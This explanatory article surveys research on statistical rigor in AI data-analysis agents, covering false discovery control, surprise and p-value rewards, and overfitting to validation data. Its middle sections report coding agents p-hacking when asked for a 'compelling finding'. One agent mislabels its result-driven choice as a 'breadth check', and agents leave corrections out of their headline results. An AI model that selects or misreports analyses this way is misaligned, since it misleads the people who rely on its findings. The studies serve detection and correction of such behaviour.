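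An agent that chooses its next hypothesis after seeing earlier results has no fixed list of hypotheses to test. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used language models to look for patterns in the behaviour of other models, such as how often an image generator draws orange cats. Existing methods that did not correct for multiple testing had false discovery rates between 0.4 and 0.95.

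Madras and colleagues then gave half of the query budget to proposing hypotheses and half to testing them. They converted each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

With κ set to 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5, and 0.0001 gives 50. The procedure reports the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, for the largest k that satisfies

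k × (kth largest e-value) / K ≥ 1 / target rate

K is an upper limit on the number of hypotheses, set in advance. With a limit of 20 and a target of 10%, four hypotheses with e-values of 50 are enough (4 × 50 / 20 = 10), but three are not. This guarantee holds however the hypotheses are related, unlike the usual one for Benjamini-Hochberg.

The correction brought false discovery rates down to about the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Part of this loss comes from setting K too high. If the limit in the example had been 40, the method would have needed eight hypotheses with e-values of 50 to report any. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, recovers some of the loss by using the number of hypotheses actually tested. The part of the agent that chooses the next hypothesis receives only a rough grade of the evidence so far, to keep the guarantee valid.

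None of these corrections can fix an invalid p-value. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* gives the example of generated code that accidentally trains a model on the validation data. The resulting p-values are too low, and a correction that relies on them will let false discoveries through.

These methods control what an agent reports after a search with fixed weights. Using them in a training reward would be harder because the count would have to include every hypothesis sampled during the whole training run, not just those in the current group. The testing half would also become training data, like any validation set whose scores serve as rewards.

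### Rewarding a change of belief

A reward for changing a belief gives nothing for confirming what everyone knows. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use Bayesian surprise, which measures how far evidence moves an observer's beliefs. The observer is a language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments. The software asks it n times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment on the data, and asks n times again with the results in the prompt. If the model answers "true" a times before the experiment and b times after it, then

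belief before = (1 + a) / (2 + n)

belief after = (1 + a + b) / (2 + 2n)

If n is 30 and the model answers "true" 24 times before and 3 times after, its belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45. The original system counted a surprise whenever the belief crossed 0.5, as it does here. A revision from February 2026 instead uses a reward that grows with the change in belief, which is 0.33 in this case.

The formula includes the first set of answers because the model's later answers tend not to reflect its earlier belief. When Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether health strongly predicts lifespan, its belief was 0.96. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers alone gave 0.51, as if it had no earlier belief. The formula gave 0.74.

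AutoDiscovery uses surprise to guide a tree search, without changing the model's weights. The search returns most often to branches that have produced surprises, but it also explores neglected ones. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods.

People with postgraduate training in science or engineering found 67% of the hypotheses from the search for belief changes surprising. They found between 11% and 21% surprising when the reward was GPT-4o's direct opinion of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was. However, people's ratings of interest and usefulness were almost the same under all four rewards.

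Surprise may also favour false discoveries. If only 1% of hypotheses are true instead of 10%, then by the earlier arithmetic 86% of discoveries would be false, even with one honest test per hypothesis. Confirming such improbable hypotheses would change a well-informed observer's beliefs the most. More of AutoDiscovery's surprises went the other way, from expecting an effect to finding no support for it, but a test with too little data can also produce that result. The surprise formula doesn't correct for either problem.

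Another weakness is that the original system compares every hypothesis with the model's initial beliefs, even after the search has found closely related results. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief about each hypothesis. The number of surprises fell by about 37%. In a check with human experts, earlier findings were informative about 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

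Correcting the reward alone barely changed the number of hypotheses the search found that were still surprising given the earlier findings. The number rose by 31% only when the researchers also changed how the search picks hypotheses, so that it skipped those that earlier findings made predictable and preferred those least like anything already tested. Both results are about search, and nobody in either study trained a policy on surprise.

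### Fisher-R1 and the reward for a correct p-value

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a reward for reporting the correct p-value, whatever its size. The agent gets a question, a hypothesis and a dataset, then chooses a test, runs it in the programming language R, and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. A correct p-value of 0.62 can earn the full reward, so the policy has no general incentive to make effects look significant.

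Agents can choose an unsuitable statistical test even when their code runs. In one cancer dataset, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but still used linear regression, which showed a highly significant link between the number of mutations and the purity of the tumour sample. The link depended on those few values. A rank-based test, which limits the influence of extreme values, showed no significant link.

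To train on correct p-values, Miao and colleagues needed thousands of datasets with known answers, so they simulated them:

1. For each of 27 statistical methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafts a program that simulates suitable data. The researchers check it and fix errors.
2. The generator chooses one of five to seven cover stories, a sample size, an effect size (none, borderline or medium) and a random seed.
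3. The program creates the dataset and runs the reference method on it. The resulting p-value and decision become the answer key.
4. The software writes the question, either with or without a hint about the data, such as that the values are heavily skewed.

This produced 8,642 tasks, or about 320 per method. Some also contain missing or impossible values. The answer key records what the reference method finds, not whether the simulated effect is real. If there is no effect but chance gives a p-value of 0.03, the correct answer is still 0.03 and the correct decision is to reject the null hypothesis. This is reasonable, since an agent with only the data couldn't tell that the result was due to chance.

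The reward converts p-values to z-scores, the number of standard deviations from zero at which a normal distribution gives that two-sided p-value:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

closeness = exp(−|z(reported p) − z(reference p)|)

reward = 0.9 × closeness + 0.1 × (1 if the decision matches the answer key, otherwise 0)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. The formula treats z-scores above 5 as 5, so all p-values below about 0.0000006 count as equal. An answer gets 0 unless it includes reasoning, code and a readable result. The z-scale matters because p-values of 0.5 and 0.6 mean nearly the same thing, while 0.1 and 0.0000000001 mean very different things, though both pairs differ by about 0.1.

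Suppose the reference p-value is 0.04 and the agent's decision follows from the p-value it reports.

| Reported p-value | Closeness | Decision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.00 | Right | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.84 | Wrong | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 0.29 | Right | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Wrong | 0.23 |

When the correct p-value is 0.04, reporting 0.06 earns twice as much as reporting 0.001, although only the second leads to the right decision. This makes sense for teaching sound analysis, because 0.04 and 0.06 are almost the same evidence, while reporting 0.001 suggests a serious mistake, but it makes less sense if someone will act on the decision alone. Miao and colleagues describe the decision term mainly as a check that the decision fits the reported p-value, but the formula compares the decision with the answer key. An agent that reported 0.06 and inconsistently rejected the null hypothesis would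 therefore earn 0.86.

Miao and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that had reached the right decision. They then applied reinforcement learning with eight attempts per task, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces any group of attempts whose rewards are all equal.

### Results on real data

For the final test, Miao and colleagues built P-Bench from 425 analyses in economics, biology and medicine. Most come from published papers with public data, and the rest from teaching materials in biostatistics. Software reran each reference analysis to get the answer key, and reviewers trained in statistics checked every task. The 222 hard tasks need methods with more complicated assumptions or use datasets to which the researchers added errors. The other 203 are easy.

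The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. "Decision" means that the agent correctly decided whether to reject the null hypothesis. "Close" means that its z-score was also within 0.5 of the reference. For example, if the reference p-value is 0.04, a p-value from about 0.011 to 0.05 counts as "Close".

| Model | Easy, decision | Easy, close | Hard, decision | Hard, close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
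| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9 | 54.2 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |

Training on simulated data improved results on real data by a wide margin, and the trained models are small. Fisher-R1-14B gets close to the reference p-value about as well as GPT-5.4 does, and it is more accurate on hard decisions but less accurate on easy ones. Random guessing would get half of the decisions right, so 65.8% on the hard tasks is a modest score. Two thirds of the attempts on those tasks failed the stricter measure.

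Miao and colleagues tested the two training stages separately on the 7B model.

| Training | Easy, close | Hard, close |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 13.2 |
| Imitation only | 30.2 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 44.4 | 25.2 |
| Both | 65.7 | 30.6 |

Imitation alone did not make single attempts more reliable, but it increased the share of easy tasks on which at least one of three attempts came close, from 54.7% to 59.6%. This probably gave reinforcement learning more good attempts to reinforce. The gain therefore required both the reward and demonstrations from a stronger model. The experiment had no control with random rewards or with a reward for format alone, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the p-value formula.

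Such a control would be useful because much of the improvement came from finishing the task. In one attempt at each of the 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 with the untrained 7B model to 36 with the trained one, while choices of the wrong method fell only from 50 to 29. But the model did learn some statistics. On tasks whose reference was Spearman's rank correlation, its successes rose from 7 to 42 out of 55, and those 35 additional successes account for about 40% of the net gain in that comparison. Tasks with deliberately damaged data remained difficult, though the success rate rose from 12% to 23%.

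### Human judgement in the reference analysis

Fisher-R1 does not need a human label for each training task, but every answer key depends on someone's choice of method. Miao and colleagues left the method out of the reward because several methods may be defensible for the same question. The reward still favours the method used for the answer key whenever the alternatives give different p-values.

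In one of the simulated tasks, an agent must decide whether two groups of servers have different response times, which are heavily skewed. The reference is a Mann-Whitney test, which uses ranks and gives a p-value of 0.018. Welch's t-test, which compares averages, gives 0.071. An agent that chose it would receive a reward of about 0.52 and make the wrong decision according to the answer key. But a company that wants to know how much total time its users spend waiting needs to compare averages. The two tests compare different things, so the decision marked correct depends on which test was chosen by whoever wrote the template.

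The real tasks contain similar choices. One is to test whether therapy by phone "reduces depression" among older people in India who live alone. The estimated effect was a slight reduction, and the reference p-value of 0.876 comes from a two-sided test, which checks for a change in either direction. Since the hypothesis is that depression falls, an agent could reasonably use a one-sided test and report 0.438. Both p-values lead to the same decision, but their z-scores differ by 0.62, so the agent would fail the stricter measure. In another task, about deaths in hospital, the reference analysis uses 5,732 of 9,105 patients after filtering and handling missing data. An agent could reasonably fill in missing values instead, and might get a different answer.

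Making these choices takes less work than labelling every output, because one template supplies answers for hundreds of tasks. But a mistaken or debatable choice affects all of those tasks, and training would consistently teach it to the model.

Fisher-R1 is also given its hypothesis. Miao and colleagues note that P-Bench covers one hypothesis at a time, with a fixed significance threshold of 0.05, and does not test corrections for multiple comparisons or whether an effect is large enough to matter. An agent could test 20 outcomes, compute every p-value correctly, and still report only the significant one.

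## How agents analyse data when a particular result is wanted

Several studies from 2026 tested whether agents report results selectively in this way without being trained to. Training reinforces behaviour that the policy already produces at least some of the time, so these studies show which behaviour a reward for low p-values could reinforce. They don't show what training on significance would do, because the agents' weights were fixed.

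### One dataset and many defensible analyses

Suppose an agent has to find out whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. It has survey answers from about 150,000 people in dozens of countries, collected between 1985 and 2016. Before running a regression, it must make at least three choices:

- It can measure immigration by the stock of immigrants living in a country or by the flow of new arrivals.
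- It can compare countries with one another or look only at changes within each country over time.
- It can measure support with any of six survey questions, such as whether the government should provide for the unemployed.

These choices alone allow 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 defensible analyses, which leaves plenty of room for specification search. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a subtler problem called the garden of forking paths. An analyst may run only one test, but choose it after noticing that support for the unemployed looks lowest in countries with many immigrants. Different data would have led to a different test, so the p-value overstates the evidence even though the analyst tried no others.

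In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents try thousands of analyses of this question. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 4,392 of them, and 71% of those gave a negative effect. The choice of immigration measure mattered most. With the other choices held equal, measuring immigration as a stock reduced the odds of a positive result by 89%, while measuring it as a flow multiplied them by about five.

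### What agents report when asked for a compelling finding

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured at two times. The agent was prompted for a "compelling, defensible finding" and allowed to choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression. A single test chosen in advance would be significant in 5% of trials.

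| Agent | Trials with a significant result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

If the tests were independent, testing all 18 outcomes would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 in 60% of trials, and testing subgroups adds many more chances. Sol and the two Claude models typically reported running more than 300 tests per trial.

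The individual analyses were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written in a related simulation and ran them on fresh data with no effect, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data.

A reward for p-values below 0.05 would have many successful searches to reinforce here. As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt by Opus 5.5 had a 54% chance of a significant result. Almost every GRPO group of eight attempts would then contain both successes and failures, and the update would favour whatever search methods produced the successes. At Luna's 98%, about 85% of groups would contain only successes and so provide no learning signal.

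The researchers also gave Luna real data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, which covered 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, and Luna had to estimate the effect on employment and report the "most statistically compelling finding". Luna reported a gain of 2.97 employees per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025.

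The task was then repeated about 3,000 times on random subsets of 150 restaurants. Significance depended most on which of four employment measures the agents used and whether they adjusted for the restaurant chain. Agents chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result, and in one case 12.6 times as often. They also had preferences unrelated to significance, and counted full-time-equivalent staff without managers 39% of the time even when another measure gave a lower p-value.

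Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such selection on the restaurant data. It wrote in one report that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 would overstate the evidence. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, but it behaved almost the same way after the researchers disguised the data. However, it reported significant results in 74% of the simulated trials, so its restraint on the restaurant data is weak evidence that it will show restraint on other tasks.

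### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

A human analyst can't forget a dataset and start again, but a fresh copy of an agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much the choice of analysis depended on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full data and reports an analysis with a p-value, p.
2. Software draws random subsets of the data and runs the agent's code on each. A subset is favourable if its p-value is no higher than p, and unfavourable otherwise.
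3. A fresh copy of the agent receives each subset with the original prompt and chooses its own analysis.
4. The copies choose the original analysis on a share a₁ of the favourable subsets and a share a₀ of the unfavourable ones.

corrected p = p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

If there is no effect, favourable data occur with probability p, so the denominator is the agent's overall chance of choosing this analysis. When a₁ equals a₀, the choice didn't depend on the result and the p-value stays the same. In the restaurant study, copies of Luna chose the original analysis on 143 of 1,135 favourable subsets and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones. The formula raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of replays gives an upper limit of 0.052, so the finding narrowly misses significance at the 5% level if that limit is used.

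In the simulated trials without an effect, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. But the corrected test missed more real effects than a test chosen in advance would have. It detected the smaller effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for the test chosen in advance, and the larger effect 88% of the time, compared with 99%.

The method assumes that the agent describes its analyses accurately and would choose the same analysis again reasonably often. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any replay, so the method produced no estimate. The prompt also has to stay fixed, so the method does not cover cases where a user sees a disappointing result and asks the agent to try again.

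Using the corrected p-value as a training reward would require many extra agent runs. The smaller simulations used 240 replays per analysis, so a GRPO group of eight would need 1,920 extra runs. The estimates would also go out of date as training changed the policy's behaviour.

### Beliefs in the prompt

Miao and colleagues gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short paragraph stating a belief, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. They assigned 20 agents to each belief, and each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report. On the immigration question, the average effects reported by the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 for human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

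The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, then diverged as the agents decided what to try next. For example, two agents with opposing beliefs both found small negative associations at first. The anti-immigration agent treated them as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and added controls. The final choice of model widened the gap between the groups further.

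Readers of the final reports would have had trouble noticing this. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 reports. Human experts checked a sample of 40 reports, and 78% of these passed with a majority of their reviewers.

But the effect seems to depend on the model. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that supported its assigned belief.

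Luna still responded to significance. In another test, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked for the most compelling finding for a policy brief. Luna tried six outcomes and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", although the think tank presumably did not hope for a negative effect of immigration. Its log described the comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In replays, Luna chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The correction raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so this finding remained significant.

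### An instruction to confirm the hypothesis

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question but gave agents a more direct instruction. They told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5) each completed 20 runs per prompt.

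| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly below zero | Runs that declared support for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirm | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirm | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The changes in the estimates were within the margin of error. The instruction greatly changed Claude Code's conclusions but had little effect on its regressions, and it barely affected Codex. Pressure for a result therefore doesn't always lead to a search for lower p-values. An overconfident conclusion would not change a reward computed from the p-value, but it would raise a reward based on the stated verdict.

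But the percentages cover every model the agents fitted, not just the ones they emphasised. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, and about a fifth gave significant negative estimates. A typical run therefore had around ten favourable results to choose from without further searching, and a reward based on one reported p-value would reinforce choosing among them.

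Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing decision rules, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and significant. The number of conclusions that cited a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because eight of the plans written under the confirming prompt did contain a rule. Since 18 of the 20 runs under that prompt declared support, at least six of those eight must have done so.

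### Comparing a claim with other possible analyses

The replay method varies the data to see how the agent's choice changes. Miao and colleagues instead keep the data fixed and vary the analysis, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with supportive, opposing and neutral beliefs log every analysis they try, and an AI reviewer removes the flawed ones. The m-value then measures how extreme a reported result t is among those that remain:

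m = 2 × the smaller of (share of results ≤ t) and (share of results ≥ t)

On the immigration question, the middle 95% of the agents' z-scores ranged from a strongly significant negative effect (−5.3) to a significant positive one (2.9). Of the analyses that human teams had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. The expected share would be 5% if the teams had drawn at random from the agents' analyses. Building the comparison set cost about $100.

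A low m-value shows that a result is unusual, but an unusual analysis may be the best one if most agents make the same poor choice. A high m-value doesn't rule out selection. Luna's think-tank finding had an m-value of 0.23, because many other analyses were just as negative, even though the replays had detected selection. The m-value also depends on which beliefs the researchers assign to the agents, so adding agents with extreme views could make an extreme result look ordinary. A training reward that penalised low m-values would push the policy towards conventional analyses, whether or not they were right.

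### Adversarial experiments

Researchers can also test an agent under conditions designed to produce a false finding. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, shuffled each column of a dataset separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They made other changes that shouldn't affect a careful analyst, such as adding irrelevant columns or stating a strong belief that the answer is yes. GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 runs on the real data and 100 on the shuffled data.

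A "yes" passes if the average score on the real data is significantly above 50 and the distributions of scores on real and shuffled data overlap by less than 20%. Five of the eleven datasets passed. In five of the other six, the agent's average answer was already "no". For the last, the question was whether schools with fewer students per teacher perform better. The average score was 56, but the overlap was 28%, which was too high to pass.

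Relying on a single run is the greater danger, since every dataset produced a "yes" at least once. Some positive answers on shuffled data rested on one favourable statistical model among several. One agent was asked whether age, sex and help from others affect how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts. One model gave a p-value of 0.012 for sex but showed no significant effect of age or help, and a second showed no significant effects. The agent still gave a score of 60 and called it a weak yes. Rewolinski and colleagues don't report how often this happened. In other false positives, the agent simply misread the results, such as when it gave a score of 80 to a claim whose tests had p-values of 0.78 and 0.87.

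Shuffling reveals whether an agent finds effects in noise. It can't expose a misleading correlation in the real data, such as one caused by a variable the agent didn't control for, because shuffling removes that correlation too.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration normally means publishing the hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data. It offers less protection when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, because a researcher can try different prompts first and preregister the one that gave the wanted result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the prompts, settings, statistical test and rules for which models are eligible, then running the study on the first eligible model released afterwards.

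The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect. One was to detect AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots existed. The other was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where the second day is lower about half the time. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The hack failed on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of seven hacks failed on the next model.

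The threshold for the diaries is low. With 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the 184 valid results did. Of the valid results, 44 (24%) were hacks, and 27% of those hacks carried over to the next model. Success on one model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next, as the protocol requires, but this also suggests that many of the hacks were chance results.

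Thomas and colleagues studied models that label data rather than agents that choose analyses. A complete preregistration would leave such agents no analyses to choose, which would prevent specification search but also the exploration that makes agents useful. Preregistration also couldn't supply training rewards, because the average wait for the next eligible model between August 2025 and May 2026 would have been two weeks.

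### Reporting every analysis

Software can log every analysis an agent runs, so another safeguard is to publish them all and correct the results for how many were run. Rewolinski and colleagues note that such reports quickly become too large for people to review. The correction also has a flaw that better logging can't fix.

On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsets of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the replays chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26. A log omits the tests that the agent would have run on different data, which is the problem of forking paths. The list was therefore too short to guarantee a valid correction, even though correcting for it had already made the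 result non-significant. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053.

Agents also tend to leave their corrections out of the main result. In the simulated trials without an effect, Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in their reports. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the main result, so a reward based only on the p-value they did return would have given these false findings full credit.

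## How repeated use of held-out data inflates the score

Even when the scoring code is correct, choosing the highest of many validation scores exaggerates a model's quality, for the same reason that choosing the lowest of many p-values exaggerates the evidence for an effect. The resulting gap between validation and test scores ranges from almost nothing in some studies to more than 20 points in others.

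### How much luck adds

Suppose an agent builds 100 models that are all right 80% of the time, and scores each one on the same 1,000 validation examples. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

If the models make their mistakes independently, the highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring model therefore looks about 3.2 points better than it is. The table shows how this difference changes with the number of models and examples.

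| Models tried | Inflation with 1,000 examples | Inflation with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

Trying ten times as many models adds about a point to the inflation in the first column, while using ten times as many examples cuts inflation by more than two thirds.

Models from one agent tend to make many of the same mistakes, which also reduces the inflation. If the validation set happens to be easy, all their scores rise together and no model gains an advantage. When the chance errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, so 3.2 points becomes 1.6.

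Real models also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that is luck:

expected overstatement = e² / (s² + e²) × √(s² + e²) × κ

Here s is the spread of true quality among the candidates, e is the spread of the chance error specific to each one, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates, about 2.5 for 100 candidates. If s and e are both 1.3 points, the best of 100 candidates appears to be about 4.5 points better than the average one, and half of that lead is real. When the candidates hardly differ in true quality, nearly all of the lead is luck.

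### When each score shapes the next attempt

These calculations assume that the list of models is fixed before scoring starts. An agent that reads each score before its next attempt can inflate the result much further.

For example, an agent might submit 100 sets of random guesses for 1,000 yes-or-no validation labels. The best set will get about 54% right. The agent never sees the labels, but each score reveals a little about them, so it can do better by using all 100 scores. It keeps every set that scored above 50%, reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote. Each set is now right on only about 51% of the validation examples, but the vote is right on about 60%. With 1,000 sets of guesses, the vote reaches about 79%, while the best single set reaches 55%. On new examples, all of these methods would be right half the time.

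In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that models chosen adaptively still perform as expected on new data if the person or program choosing them receives only limited information about the held-out data. Blum and Hardt (2015) applied this idea to machine learning competitions in *The Ladder*. Organisers had been limiting the precision of scores and the rate of resubmission without a good theory of how much either helped. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, updates a participant's best score only when a new submission beats the old one, and it rounds the score it releases. They proved that the resulting leaderboard stays accurate under adaptive use, and tested it on real submissions to a Kaggle competition.

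The protection weakens if one participant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many examples. Agents that query the same validation set and share their findings would probably create a similar problem.

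### Counting the models an agent could have chosen

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a bound from this theory that depends on how many different models the agent could have ended up with. The derivation has three steps:

1. Take one model that someone chose without using the validation data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its score on n examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²).
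2. Suppose the agent's final model must come from a list of M models that doesn't depend on the validation data. The probability that any model on the list misses by more than ε is at most M times as large.
3. Set this probability equal to an acceptable risk δ and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2M / δ) / (2n))

With 1,000 examples and a 5% risk of a larger error, the margin is 4.3 points for one model and 6.4 points for 100 models. These margins are wider than the average inflation in the first table because they allow for unlucky samples.

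For an adaptive agent, M has to count every model it might have chosen if the feedback had been different. If each query returns the full accuracy score on 5,000 examples, that score can take 5,001 values, so after 50 queries there are so many possible sequences of scores that the margin exceeds 20 points.

Bertran and colleagues shrink M with a stricter version of the Ladder that answers each query with a single bit:

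1. Before the run, the researchers fix a maximum number of queries and a maximum number of improvements.
2. The agent submits a model, and the software scores it on the validation set without revealing the score.
3. If the model beats the best one so far, it becomes the new best and the software answers "improved". Otherwise, the software answers "not improved".
4. The agent uses the answer to decide what to try next. The run stops when it reaches either limit.

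Once the agent's random choices are fixed, each possible sequence of answers leads to one model. In principle, we could list all those models without using the validation data, by feeding the agent every possible sequence of answers. The real run must end with a model on that list, so the bound applies.

The list is short because improvements are rare. The first submission always counts as an improvement. With a limit of 50 queries, the model at the jth improvement depends only on where the other j − 1 improvements fell among the remaining 49 queries. Bertran and colleagues allowed seven improvements and divided the 5% risk equally among them. With 5,000 examples, the formula gives these margins:

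| Improvement | Possible sequences of answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | ±2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | ±3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | ±3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | ±4.7 points |

With 95% probability, all the margins hold at once. So if the intervals around two models don't overlap, the later model is better on the whole population, not just on the validation set. A more precise inequality for classification accuracy narrows the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification datasets in the study. The guarantee fails if researchers choose the limits after seeing the results.

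Many systems give an agent far more than one bit of feedback. *VERSE* (2026), a system that improves the software around a language model, tells its agent after each round which validation tasks the latest edit fixed or broke. The system then uses accuracy on those same tasks to select the final version. The paper acknowledges that this accuracy can overstate test accuracy and gives a bound on the gap that depends on how much information the feedback reveals.

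### Strategies that survive compression to 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested whether the successful strategies of research agents are simple enough for this theory to explain why they don't overfit. They gave agents running Claude Opus eight tasks:

- predicting income from census data
- classifying synthetic gene data
- detecting sentiment in film reviews
- classifying images from CIFAR-10
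- classifying images from ImageNet
- training a model that generates images
- training a reward model on human preferences
- training a language model on Wikipedia text

For the language model, the validation set had 5 million tokens. The others had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples.

An explorer agent ran up to several hundred experiments per task and saw only the validation score of each. Whenever it set a new best score, a second agent compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. One prompt specified a type of image network, its layer sizes, the optimiser and the batch size. A fresh copy of Claude then received the prompt and the training data, but no validation scores, code or logs from the explorer, so any information about the validation set had to pass through the prompt.

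The copy came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 new bests with either prompt length. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In one language-modelling run, the strategy still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but results were much worse at 8. Copies that received an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempts, which shows that the prompts carried information.

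With the one-bit Ladder, explorers learned only whether each model had improved. On all eight tasks, they did as well on the test set as explorers that saw full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues infer that agents mostly choose between strategies whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. On the classification tasks, the final validation and test scores under the Ladder differed by at most 1.9 points.

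They then made overfitting easy, to check that the compression test could fail. They told the explorer to maximise validation performance by any means and gave it the validation examples, which it used for training. For some tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result. Copies working from 128-token prompts failed to reproduce any of these 38 results, a sensitivity of 100%. They also failed on 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, so the specificity was 91%.

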